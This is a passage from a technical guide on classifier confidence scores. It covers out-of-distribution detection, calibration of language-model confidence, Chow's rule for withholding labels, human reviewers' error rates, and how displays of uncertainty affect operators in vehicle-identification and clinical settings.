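Subtracting 10 from every raw score in the first vehicle example left the percentages unchanged, but it would raise the energy from −2.1 to 7.9, and a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows a familiar and an unfamiliar picture with almost equal confidence scores, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The method needs only the raw scores and no retraining. It cannot distinguish the combine harvester with raw scores of 6, 2, 1 and 0 from a personnel carrier with the same scores, because both have an energy of −6.0.

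Scores built on the raw outputs are also poor at separating ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues took photographs containing several labelled objects from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels. The networks were unsure about these photographs even though they were familiar, and the scores distinguished them from unfamiliar images in only about 60% of pairs. For striped patterns, which fit none of the labels, the scores did about as well as guessing.

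Distance and energy can miss different cases, so combining them may help. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that a combination worked better than either part alone when labeling every pixel of an image. Li and colleagues, working with whole images, found that combinations helped for some networks and test sets but not consistently.

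Disagreement among several models can separate two kinds of doubt that an average hides. Suppose that two networks each give "truck" and "personnel carrier" 50%. Both find the image ambiguous. Now suppose that one gives "truck" 95% and the other gives "personnel carrier" 95%. The averages are again 50% each, but the networks have learned different rules and this image exposes the difference. In symbols, where entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread:

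disagreement = entropy of the average scores − average entropy of each model's scores

Measuring disagreement between models requires training and running several of them. It fails when the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same images. Li and colleagues also point out that disagreement shrinks as the models get more training data on familiar objects, even though just as many unfamiliar objects remain in the world. In their experiment, which mathematically approximated a large set of models, detection of unfamiliar objects got worse as the training set grew. Averaging models is a good way to calibrate scores on known objects, as Roschewitz and colleagues found, but it gives weaker evidence that an object is known.

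Li and colleagues measured the remaining risk with 14 image classifiers. They set the alarm to stay silent for 95% of familiar images. On average, alarms based on the top confidence score, the energy score and two related measures then also stayed silent for more than 60% of unfamiliar images. On a hypothetical road with 1,000 objects, 20 of them outside the list, an alarm with those rates would go off for 49 familiar objects and about 8 unfamiliar ones, and miss the other 12. Such an alarm may still be worth having, but an operator should not take its silence as confirmation that an object is on the list. The rates will differ for another classifier and another road, so the developer has to measure them.

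### Scores from language models

Organisations increasingly use general language models as classifiers, by giving the model a text or a picture and a list of labels to choose from. The developer can then get a confidence score in at least two ways. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so the developer can read off the probability of the tokens that make up the label. The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds hedging and refusal as a further signal, and warns that these measures are not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

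The probability of a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "personnel carrier" takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the whole label has a probability of 0.45. Labels with more tokens therefore tend to score lower, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.67. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, which leaves the confidence the model states as the only convenient score.

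ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 questions with four options each. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on questions about physical scenes and about exact words in books. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date is no substitute for a calibration check.

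The questions included some whose answers no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models mostly gave 25% as their confidence on these, and guessed right more often than that. This is encouraging for a display, but the right answer was always among the four options, and an object outside the list is a harder case. Adding "none of these" to the prompt lets the model reject the listed options, but whether it does so for the right objects also needs testing.

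The stated confidence of smaller models is of very little use. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. It also reports that a measure computed from token probabilities was substantially better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

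Whether token probabilities are a better guide than stated confidence can depend on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. After the bare question, the token score ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 57% of pairs, compared with 70% for stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answer, the token score reached 76%, and its average value rose from 0.15 to 0.73. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which score had the lower ECE.

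Most of this effect came from the wording of the instruction. A developer building a display should therefore record token probabilities under the exact prompt the operator's system uses, and repeat the calibration test whenever someone edits the prompt. Neither score was good enough to show without correction in that study, where the average ECE was 43 points for stated confidence and 31 for token probabilities.

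Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that language models do not normally learn to state their confidence, and trains them with a penalty that is smallest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their own accuracy, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Using the signal to steer the stated confidence lowered calibration error. This requires access to the model's internal numbers, so it is possible only with open models or for the companies that build closed ones.

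A model's stated confidence remains less reliable on unfamiliar material even after training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) drew several answers to each question, took the most common one, and averaged the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. Additional training cut expected calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar questions and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. The trained model was slightly worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than the untrained model had been on familiar ones.

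Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, come in two main kinds. Some write the label as text, and everything above about tokens and prompts applies to them. Others, such as CLIP, compute how well the picture matches a short description of each label. Applying softmax to those match scores brings back the closed-world assumption, because a harvester must again match one description better than the rest. Some of the well-calibrated classifiers in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues started from CLIP, but the researchers had given them a fixed list of labels and trained them further on each task, so their results are not evidence that unmodified CLIP is well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* tested only text questions, so its figures don't measure how reliable a model's stated confidence is on a blurred photograph.

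### Checks before a score reaches the screen

The overall ECE can be low even when the scores for one label are unreliable. Suppose a classifier makes 200 guesses with scores of about 0.8, and 160 of them are right, so the scores look perfectly calibrated. If 150 of those guesses are "truck", with 135 right, and 50 are "personnel carrier", with 25 right, then "personnel carrier, 80%" is wrong half the time. The developer should draw a reliability diagram for each label and check most carefully the labels that someone might act on.

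Checking calibration takes more test images than people tend to expect. If a score band contains 50 labels and 80% of them are right, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. With 400 labels, it is about 4. When a rare label has only a dozen test images, the developer cannot tell whether its score is calibrated, and the display should not present it as calibrated.

The score also needs a separate test for each operating condition, including night, dust, every type of camera, and every region where the system will run. If the score is reliable by day but not at night, it should not appear on night images until someone has corrected and retested it.

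The test set should contain the labels in roughly the same proportions as the place of use, or the developer should correct the scores for the difference. This condition is easy to overlook because the difference doesn't show in the individual images. Suppose that a test set contains equal numbers of trucks and personnel carriers, and that "personnel carrier, 80%" is right 80% of the time. On a road where one vehicle in 20 is a personnel carrier and the rest are trucks, images that look the same would be personnel carriers only 17% of the time. (The 4 to 1 odds from the image are multiplied by the 1 to 19 odds of meeting a carrier on that road, which gives 4 to 19.) The Patriot crews of 2003 faced a similar imbalance, with thousands of friendly flights for every missile.

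The last check uses objects that belong to none of the labels. Calibration in the ordinary sense has no meaning for them, since every label is wrong and any score above zero is too high, but the developer can count how many land in each score band. The objects should include some that look nothing like the listed ones and some that resemble them, such as buses and harvesters, which are the harder test. In the invented table of 1,000 images, the top band held 500 labels, of which 435 were right. If 60 unlisted objects at the place of use also score above 0.9, the band holds 560 labels, and the share that are right falls from 87% to 78%.

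## Deciding when to withhold the guess

A developer with calibrated scores can set the classifier to withhold its label when the score is too low and pass the image to a person. Someone has to choose the threshold, the lowest score at which the classifier still shows its label. Raising it withholds more wrong labels but also sends more correctly labelled images for review.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the standard answer in a 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Let a wrong label cost E and a manual review cost R, in any common unit, such as money. A correct label costs nothing, and for the moment the reviewer never makes a mistake. A label with a calibrated score of p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so

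expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × E

cost of withholding = R

Answering is no dearer than withholding when (1 − p) × E ≤ R. Dividing by E and rearranging gives the rule:

answer when p ≥ 1 − R/E

If a wrong label costs 10 and a review costs 1, the threshold for showing a label is 0.9. A label that scores 0.95 has an expected cost of 0.5, which is less than the cost of a review, while one that scores 0.8 has an expected cost of 2, which is more. The "personnel carrier" that scored 39% in the first example would go to a reviewer. If a review cost 5, the threshold would drop to 0.5. With four labels, the top score is always at least 0.25, so the classifier should never withhold its label if a review costs more than three-quarters as much as a mistake.

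Some mistakes do more harm than others, so the threshold can differ by label. If a wrong "personnel carrier" is 100 times as bad as withholding the guess, and a wrong "truck" is 5 times as bad, the thresholds are 0.99 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.99 is hard to justify, because the developer needs around a thousand test images with scores in that range to tell 99% accuracy from 98%.

The rule depends on an accurate score. Images in the overconfident top band of the earlier calibration table would pass a threshold of 0.9, although reviewing them would be cheaper at these costs. Unfamiliar inputs can pass even when the scores are calibrated, so it makes sense to add a separate check, such as a distance or energy score, and to withhold the label if the image fails either test.

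### Error against the share answered

Developers usually plot the effect of different thresholds before choosing one. They sort the test images from highest to lowest score, then calculate the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on up to all of them. The resulting curve shows the error rate among answered images on the vertical axis and the share of images answered on the horizontal axis. If the scores are useful, the curve rises to the right, because each step adds images that the classifier is more likely to get wrong.

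In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 images, a classifier scores 700 at 0.9 or above and gets 14 of those wrong. It gets 90 of the other 300 wrong. Its error rate is 10.4% if it answers for every image and 2% if it answers only for the 700, but somebody still has to label the other 300.

With E = 10 and R = 1, always answering costs 104 × 10 = 1,040. If the reviewers are always right, withholding the 300 costs 140 for the remaining mistakes and 300 for the reviews, or 440 in all. If the reviewers are wrong on 20% of the 300, they add 60 mistakes at a cost of 600, which brings the total back to 1,040. There are then 74 mistakes instead of 104, but the reviews cost as much as the 30 avoided mistakes would have.

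Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes changes the rule. If the reviewer errs with probability h, withholding costs R + h × E, and so

answer when p ≥ 1 − R/E − h

With h = 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Suppose that 150 of the 300 images scored between 0.7 and 0.9, with 30 wrong labels, and the other 150 scored below 0.7, with 60 wrong. The reviewers would also get 30 of the first group wrong, so sending them those images costs 150 and prevents nothing. Withholding only the lower group is cheaper:

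| Policy | Mistakes | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 104 | 0 | 1,040 |
| Withhold below 0.9, reviewers never err | 14 | 300 | 440 |
| Withhold below 0.9, reviewers err on 20% | 74 | 300 | 1,040 |
| Withhold below 0.7, reviewers err on 20% | 74 | 150 | 890 |

The right threshold for withholding a guess depends on the operator as well as the classifier's test results. If a tired or hurried analyst replaces a trained one, the threshold should change even if the software stays the same.

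### How good the reviewer is on the hard cases

The h in the formula is the reviewer's error rate on the withheld images, which can be much higher than on images in general. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had been right 96% of the time on the images used to tune the system. Online workers who later judged images the model had withheld, without any information about the model, were right 58% of the time. The workers were not the same people as the volunteers, but the withheld images were also much harder, with animals that were distant, camouflaged or partly out of view.

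People tended to fail on the same images as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66% of the images it classified correctly and 51% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Across the full test set, the model was right on 58% of the images it withheld. Reweighting the survey results to that mix puts human accuracy at about 60%, so handing those images to people would have gained very little.

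In medicine the results are more encouraging. In 2024, Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, pointed out that the usual curve ignores what happens to withheld cases, and so makes it look best to withhold everything. They proposed a joint curve instead:

joint error = (model's mistakes on answered cases + doctors' mistakes on withheld cases) ÷ all cases

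At one end of the error curve the model answers every case, and at the other the doctors do. If the score is useful, the curve dips between the two ends. If the score were random, the curve would be a straight line, and no mixture of model and doctors could have a lower error rate than the better of the two working alone.

The researchers drew these curves for ovarian tumours, using ultrasound images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the scans, about 14 for each examination, and tissue analysis supplied the correct diagnosis. With a well-chosen threshold, the model and doctors together did better than either alone for every type of model tested. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combination's F1 score (which penalises both missed cancers and false alarms) was about 4% higher than either's alone, and it took 75% less of the doctors' time. Beyond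 a certain point, referring more cases to doctors made the results worse.

The best share of cases for the model to answer varied widely between models with similar accuracy. It was 60% for one model and 95% for an ordinary network with temperature scaling. Unfamiliar hospitals and machines required more help from doctors. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not work in a new setting, so the developer has to collect data there.

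In a second arrangement tested, a less experienced doctor and the model both assessed each patient, and an expert decided when the two disagreed or the model withheld its guess. Performance then depended less on the choice of model or threshold. This arrangement takes more staff time because a person sees every case, but it suits an organisation that already has two readers.

All of these calculations combine the model's output with judgements the doctors made separately. They assume that a doctor who receives a case with the guess withheld will decide exactly as before.

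### What people do when the answer is missing

Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption with 198 online workers. Each judged 80 withheld images, 20 in each of four conditions: no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both messages. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half. The workers' accuracy rose from 58.4% with no message to 61.9% with only the message that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that people took this message as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder.

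When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction without a warning were right 42% of the time, 8.7 percentage points less than with no message. When it was right, seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points. The gain was smaller than the loss because people already agreed with most of the correct predictions. At those rates, showing predictions improves overall accuracy only if more than 63% of them are right, and this model fell short of that on the images whose predictions were withheld.

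*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect with text. Its 108 participants decided whether phrases such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand" came from someone describing a laptop or a jacket. A simulated aid always gave correct suggestions for the clear phrases. For the ten ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct suggestions, a second wrong suggestions, and a third none.

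People shown correct suggestions labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly, compared with 69% for people shown no suggestions and 42% for people shown wrong ones. The seven-point gain from correct suggestions was not statistically significant, but wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 points. If those effects held for a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, the aid would need to be right about 79% of the time on ambiguous phrases before its suggestions were worth showing. More than half of the people shown wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not affected them.

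In this experiment, participants rated the aid's performance, competence and trustworthiness about the same whether or not it withheld suggestions, though developers sometimes worry that withholding them will make an aid look incompetent. The task was short and the stakes were low. The aid also never withheld a suggestion for an easy phrase, and doing so might annoy people more.

A newer trial with clinicians found that withholding a model's guess can replace one kind of error with another. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients unaided, then six with a model that scored each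 of the three causes. For about half the clinicians, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong score and a few correct ones. Those clinicians first had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

For the diagnoses on which the model was wrong or would have withheld its score, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without need | Left untreated despite need |
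|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Scores withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding removed the extra unnecessary treatments that wrong scores had caused, but missed treatments stayed as high as when those scores were shown. Clinicians therefore still left more patients untreated than they did without AI, which may be the more dangerous mistake in respiratory failure. A calculation that uses a single penalty E for every error would not reveal this change.

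Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read "defers" as "found nothing", despite the box they ticked, or the scores that remained on the screen may have drawn their attention away from the diagnosis that had no score. If the second is right, a video feed that labels three vehicles and leaves a fourth blank could likewise draw an operator's attention away from the fourth.

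Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision aid at work, and by 2 points among those who had. Experience might explain the difference, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the trial was too small for a firm comparison. The trial's results also call for caution because the unaided cases always came first and the researchers found a selection problem after collecting the data. They also used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld scores were wrong, whereas a real system would withhold many more correct ones.

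### When "unknown" sounds like an answer

Clinicians seem to have taken a missing answer as reassurance, but in combat identification it has often been treated as a sign of a threat. The U.S. Naval Institute (1989) described a long-standing practice in which an aircraft had to prove that it was friendly or would almost certainly count as hostile. The Tornado crew faced this risk in 2003 when their aircraft did not answer the Patriot's electronic query.

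Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a similar problem for soldiers in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Their aid recognised friendly soldiers by a reply from the transponders they carry. If no reply came, it reported "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder was broken. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers. Half were told how reliable the aid was, and they adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others as its reliability changed. Participants' reliance on the aid correlated with their trust in its feedback, but not with their beliefs about its reliability.

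The chance that an "unknown" is a friend also depends on how many friends and enemies are in the area, which makes it hard to judge from experience. Suppose that one friendly transponder in ten fails and that enemies never reply. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, the aid will report 19 unknowns, of whom 9 (47%) are friends. Among 50 of each, it will report 55 unknowns, of whom only 5 (9%) are friends.

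People do not always shoot when the aid gives no signal. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested a rifle-mounted device whose lamp lit up for a friend and stayed dark for anyone else. The 24 participants shot fewer friends and more enemies with the device than without it, and still leaned towards holding fire. With a handheld map of friendly positions, they also shot fewer friends than with no aid, but leaned towards shooting.

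In a second experiment, participants shot at friends significantly more often when the map lagged ten seconds behind the soldiers' real movements, even when they had been told about the delay. Bryant and Smith's results therefore give less reason than Wang and colleagues' to rely on disclosure alone. One possible reason for the difference is that a soldier told "the map is ten seconds old" must still work out, under fire, where everyone is now, while a reliability figure is easier to apply.

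A classifier's "unknown" can cover a truck in heavy dust, a vehicle halfway between two labels, or a bus, so it does not indicate whether the object is hostile. A message such as "No identification made: image too dark" gives the operator more information than "unknown" and is harder to mistake for a category of object. If test results are available, the display can add what such objects usually turned out to be in that area. It should give a reason only if the developer has confirmed by testing that the system can distinguish dark images from unfamiliar objects, because the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

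### No label, a label on request, or a label with a warning

Withholding a label from the screen does not require deleting it. The display can show no label at all, hide the label until the operator asks for it, or show it with a warning. (A coloured flag on a low-scoring label is a version of the third design.)

The evidence favours showing no label when the withheld guesses are poor. In the Serengeti experiment, people did best when they saw only the message that the model had deferred. Accuracy averaged about 59% when they saw both the message and the prediction, almost the same as when they saw neither. The message seems to have offset the harm done by the prediction without improving accuracy any further. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other data or for people with more expertise, although the two specialists they tested also did better when told that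 the model had deferred.

Hiding the label deprives reviewers of useful help when many of the withheld guesses are right. In the invented batch, the classifier was right on 210 of the 300 images below the threshold, or 70%. That is above the break-even point of 63% in the Serengeti experiment but below the break-even point of 79% for ambiguous phrases. Neither break-even point will apply directly to a video feed, but a developer can measure the one for that feed by showing the same withheld images to some reviewers with the label and to others without it.

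None of these experiments tested a label that appears only on request. With this design, operators who are sure of the answer never see the guess, but those who ask for it will mostly be in doubt, and they are the easiest to sway. In the Serengeti experiment, showing the prediction increased agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when people were unsure and by 4.5 points when they were confident. The system can at least record each request, so it is possible to check whether operators open nearly every hidden label, in which case hiding the labels only adds a warning and an extra click.

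For an action that nobody can undo, such as firing a weapon, showing no label is the safer default. For sorting wildlife photographs, where somebody can correct a mistake later, a label with a warning may be good enough if it saves time.

### Review load and the cases nobody checks

Withholding can save a lot of work when a person would otherwise have to check everything. Bondi and colleagues set their system to withhold about 1% of images, so a person would review about 1,000 of a month's 109,000 photographs, taking at most three hours. The paper estimates that reviewing them all would take 302 hours, at ten seconds per image. But it also allows only one second for an easy image, which would reduce the full review to about 33 hours and the saving to around 90%.

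Withholding labels creates review work that didn't exist when the classifier answered everything. If each of the 300 images in the invented batch takes 30 seconds to review, the batch takes two and a half hours. A dust storm that doubles the number of low scores also doubles the queue, on a day when the reviewers are probably already busy. Reviewers who fall behind may hurry and make more mistakes, which raises h. The developer can cap the share withheld, as Bondi and colleagues did by choosing the most accurate threshold within a fixed limit, but then operators will see some labels with scores that the cost rule would have rejected. The organisation has to decide in advance whether to cap the share, add reviewers or stop using the classifier until the storm passes.

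The other drawback is that operators may check the 700 answered images less carefully. Fourteen of those labels are wrong, but an operator who has learned that the system sends doubtful cases for review has little reason to look for them. Checking is also dull and rarely finds an error, since only one label in 50 is wrong. Under similar conditions, people watching the steady engine monitor in the 1993 experiment missed most of its failures. The trials of withheld answers described here did not measure whether people neglect unflagged cases, so the size of this effect is unknown. It matters most for unfamiliar objects with high scores, because the system will answer them without flagging them.

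An organisation can at least track these errors by sending reviewers a random sample of answered images along with the withheld ones, without saying which are which. Sampling one in 20 would give reviewers 35 more images from each batch of 1,000. At an error rate of 2%, they would usually find one mistake or none in a single batch's sample, but 20 batches would provide 700 checked labels, enough to notice if the rate had risen to 5%.

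## Showing confidence beside a single answer

Labels that pass a threshold are not equally reliable. With a threshold of 0.7, one label on the screen may have scored 0.71 and the next 0.99, and an operator who sees only the labels will treat them alike. The developer can show the score as well, but has to choose a form for it. The table takes an invented label, "truck", with a calibrated score of 0.8:

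| Form | What appears on the screen | What the operator can read from it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Truck, 80%" | An exact value to compare with a rule or another label | How many test images support the figure |
| Frequency | "Right for 8 of 10 labels like this" | That such labels are sometimes wrong, and how often | Which past images count as similar |
| Words | "Truck, fairly sure" | A rough level, at a glance | The number, which readers fill in differently |
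| Colour band | A green border | Which labels to check first | Differences within a band, such as 0.81 and 0.99 |
| Bar | A bar that is four-fifths full | How this label compares with others on the screen | Small differences, such as 0.80 and 0.84 |
| Dot plot | Ten dots, eight of them filled | The chance of an error, as cases to count | Anything finer than one dot |
| Trend | A line of the score over the past ten seconds | Whether the score is rising or falling | Whether the later frames added new evidence |

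None of these forms distinguishes a real truck from a combine harvester with the same score, so the separate check for unfamiliar objects is still needed.

### Comparing the forms

In 2021 Ingram and colleagues compared a plain label with three ways of displaying the classifier's score. Their 74 participants, mostly students, checked the classifier's labels for 160 pictures, 40 in each of the four conditions. One display colored the label red, yellow or green, another put a percentage beside it, and the third added a bar graph of the five highest-scoring labels. Half of the labels were wrong, and the researchers had cropped and blurred half of the pictures.

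The displays made little difference to trust or acceptance. Average trust in the classifier, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 45 with the plain label and 47 with the percentage, and the gap was not statistically significant. Participants accepted 45% to 47% of the labels, depending on the display. That variation was significant overall, but no two displays differed significantly from each other. Participants took about 19 seconds per picture with the bar graph and 16 with the plain label. Most still said they preferred having a score.

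A good display should lead people to accept more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones, and none of the three did. Clear pictures left little room for improvement, since participants accepted 87% of right labels and 7% of wrong ones. On blurred pictures they accepted 60% of right labels and 31% of wrong ones, so a useful score could have helped. The scores came from AlexNet, a 2012 network, and may have been a poor guide to which labels were right.

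Colours and numbers can each mislead in their own way. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to answer customers' emails by picking one of eight prepared replies, which a simulated AI system had ranked. About half saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the others saw a traffic light. For two of the emails, the correct reply was second in the ranking:

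| Top reply | Correct reply | Right answers with traffic lights | Right answers with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (yellow) | 0.24 (red) | 43 of 51 | 51 of 53 |
| 0.57 (yellow) | 0.43 (yellow) | 45 of 51 | 35 of 53 |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light discouraged people from choosing the correct reply to the first email. For the second, two replies had yellow lights, so people had to choose between them without help from the colors, while the decimals still showed which one scored higher. Two emails are weak evidence, and the researchers could not explain a difference between the groups on a third. But their suggested cause is plausible, because sorting scores into bands exaggerates the difference between scores on either side of a boundary and hides differences within a band.

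The developer therefore needs a reason for the boundary's position, which the cost rule for withholding labels supplies. If checking a label costs a fifth as much as a mistake, and the checker is reliable, labels with confidence below 0.8 are worth checking. Green can then mean "not worth checking at these costs", which an operator can act on, unlike a green that only means "high".

Dot plots have attracted interest because they can show a spread of estimates as well as a single value. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that tested them with online participants, who each answered 40 two-option questions, such as whether a student would pass a course. In the first, 445 people worked without AI, with a model's prediction, or with the prediction and a picture of its uncertainty. Most of the improvement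 came from the prediction. Adding the picture produced a smaller gain in accuracy that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05). It also brought people's confidence in their own answers closer to their accuracy.

The second experiment, with 600 people, compared a needle on a scale with a dot plot, and a single estimate with a whole distribution. Neither choice made a detectable difference to accuracy or speed. The researchers produced the distributions by running the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case. The spread therefore shows how much the score changes when the input changes a little, not how often labels with that score are right. An operator could take tightly bunched dots as proof that the label is correct, but a model can give the same wrong answer for all 100 copies. The researchers also used the true answers to check the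 quality of the uncertainty before they showed it, which an operational system can't do for new cases.

The position of the score may matter more than its shape. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested four displays for an aid that identified targets in simulated combat. The displays showed the aid's reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh (a patch of small coloured squares mixed in proportion to the reliability), and either combined it with the target's identity in one figure or showed the two separately. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined displays, and they distinguished targets better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, where participants saw still scenes briefly, the mesh had an advantage only at lower levels of reliability. Someone following several moving vehicles has little time to look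 up scores in a side panel, so the score probably belongs on or next to the label.

### Scores that change over time

A continually updated confidence score suits an object or condition that the system monitors over time. McGuirl and Sarter published the best-known test in 2006, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, using a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, so following wrong advice can make a stall more likely. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence as it changed.

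The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The experiment compared updated confidence with one fixed figure, so it does not show that a trend line works better than a current percentage. The pilots could also feel and see how the aircraft responded, and a falling score gave them a reason to act on that evidence.

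A trend display could have helped in a case like the Tornado of 2003, whose changing path would probably have led the Patriot to reclassify it. On a video feed, though, operators should be cautious about a steady line because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A classifier that mistakes a bus for a personnel carrier in one frame will probably repeat the mistake in the next fifty. At 30 frames per second, ten seconds of high scores may look like 300 confirmations but provide little more evidence than one. A trend display should at least mark when the view of the object has changed, for example when the vehicle turns.

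### Green and yellow borders

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has studied a simpler display in a series of experiments. A model labels pictures of cats and dogs, 15 to a screen, and each picture has a green border if its score is 80% or higher and a yellow border otherwise. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Meyers, Murry and colleagues describe 80% as a conservative estimate, based on earlier research, of the point at which people start to rely on automation. They did not base it on the consequences of errors in this task.

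The main comparison is between a calibrated model and one that shows high confidence whether or not it is right. "Calibrated" here means that the model's training included outliers, so that it would give lower scores to errors and unfamiliar images. Harris and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Alarcon and colleagues in which people who worked with the calibrated model performed better, decided faster and rated the model's performance higher than people who worked with the always-confident one.

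Later experiments varied accuracy and confidence separately. When a model was accurate, its displayed confidence mattered less. Participants had the least trust and performed worst when a model was often wrong but showed high confidence. Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, had each participant work with models that differed in both accuracy and confidence, and largely replicated the result. In most cases, high confidence with low accuracy reduced trust and performance, and slowed decisions.

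Participants in these experiments could usually see when the model was wrong, for example when it labeled a dog "cat" and gave it a green border. They therefore stopped relying on the model when its confidence was unjustified. An operator looking at a blurred vehicle cannot spot the classifier's mistakes so easily, and may go on believing its scores.

Meyers and colleagues analysed written comments from 130 people who had each worked with one of the two kinds of model for ten rounds. Participants started with a bonus of $10 and lost 25 cents for every picture left with a wrong label. Those with the calibrated model remarked more than four times as often as the others that it was accurate when it was confident. They also mentioned using the colours more often, and mentioned checking every picture by hand less often. One wrote of "burning through my bonus" until they decided to look only at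 the yellow borders. Human raters sorted the remarks into categories, and the counts were not statistically tested, so they are better evidence of how people used the borders than of how large the difference was.

In the same series, Harris and colleagues showed one group errors on squirrels and other small mammals, and another group errors on cats and dogs. The small-mammal group rated their understanding of the model higher, at 3.18 out of 5 compared with 2.85, and took 9.1 seconds per correction instead of 9.6. But they corrected fewer of the five errors in each round, 4.25 compared with 4.57. Harris and colleagues warn that such a small difference may be due to chance. They also suggest that people may have become complacent and searched less carefully because the flags on unfamiliar animals were so obviously right.

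Even the better group left about one error in 12 uncorrected, although every error had a yellow border. Some participants went straight to the yellow pictures. Many others also checked the green ones, and one complained that this defeated the purpose of the algorithm. Checking only the yellow pictures was the best strategy in this task because the green ones contained no errors. A real classifier, however, will make some mistakes with high scores. In the invented calibration table, the top band alone held 65 wrong labels, all of which would have had green borders. An operator who had learned to check only yellow pictures in a training exercise like this one would miss them.

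### A correct number that people misread

An operator may not treat a calibrated score of 90% as a 90% chance. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A standard formula for the weight that a stated probability p receives is:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, people weigh probabilities at face value. A survey of people in the United States found a γ of 0.71. At that value, a stated 10% counts as about 17%, 50% as 46%, 90% as 79% and 99% as 95%. An operator who weighs probabilities this way would give "truck, 90%" too little weight, even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated.

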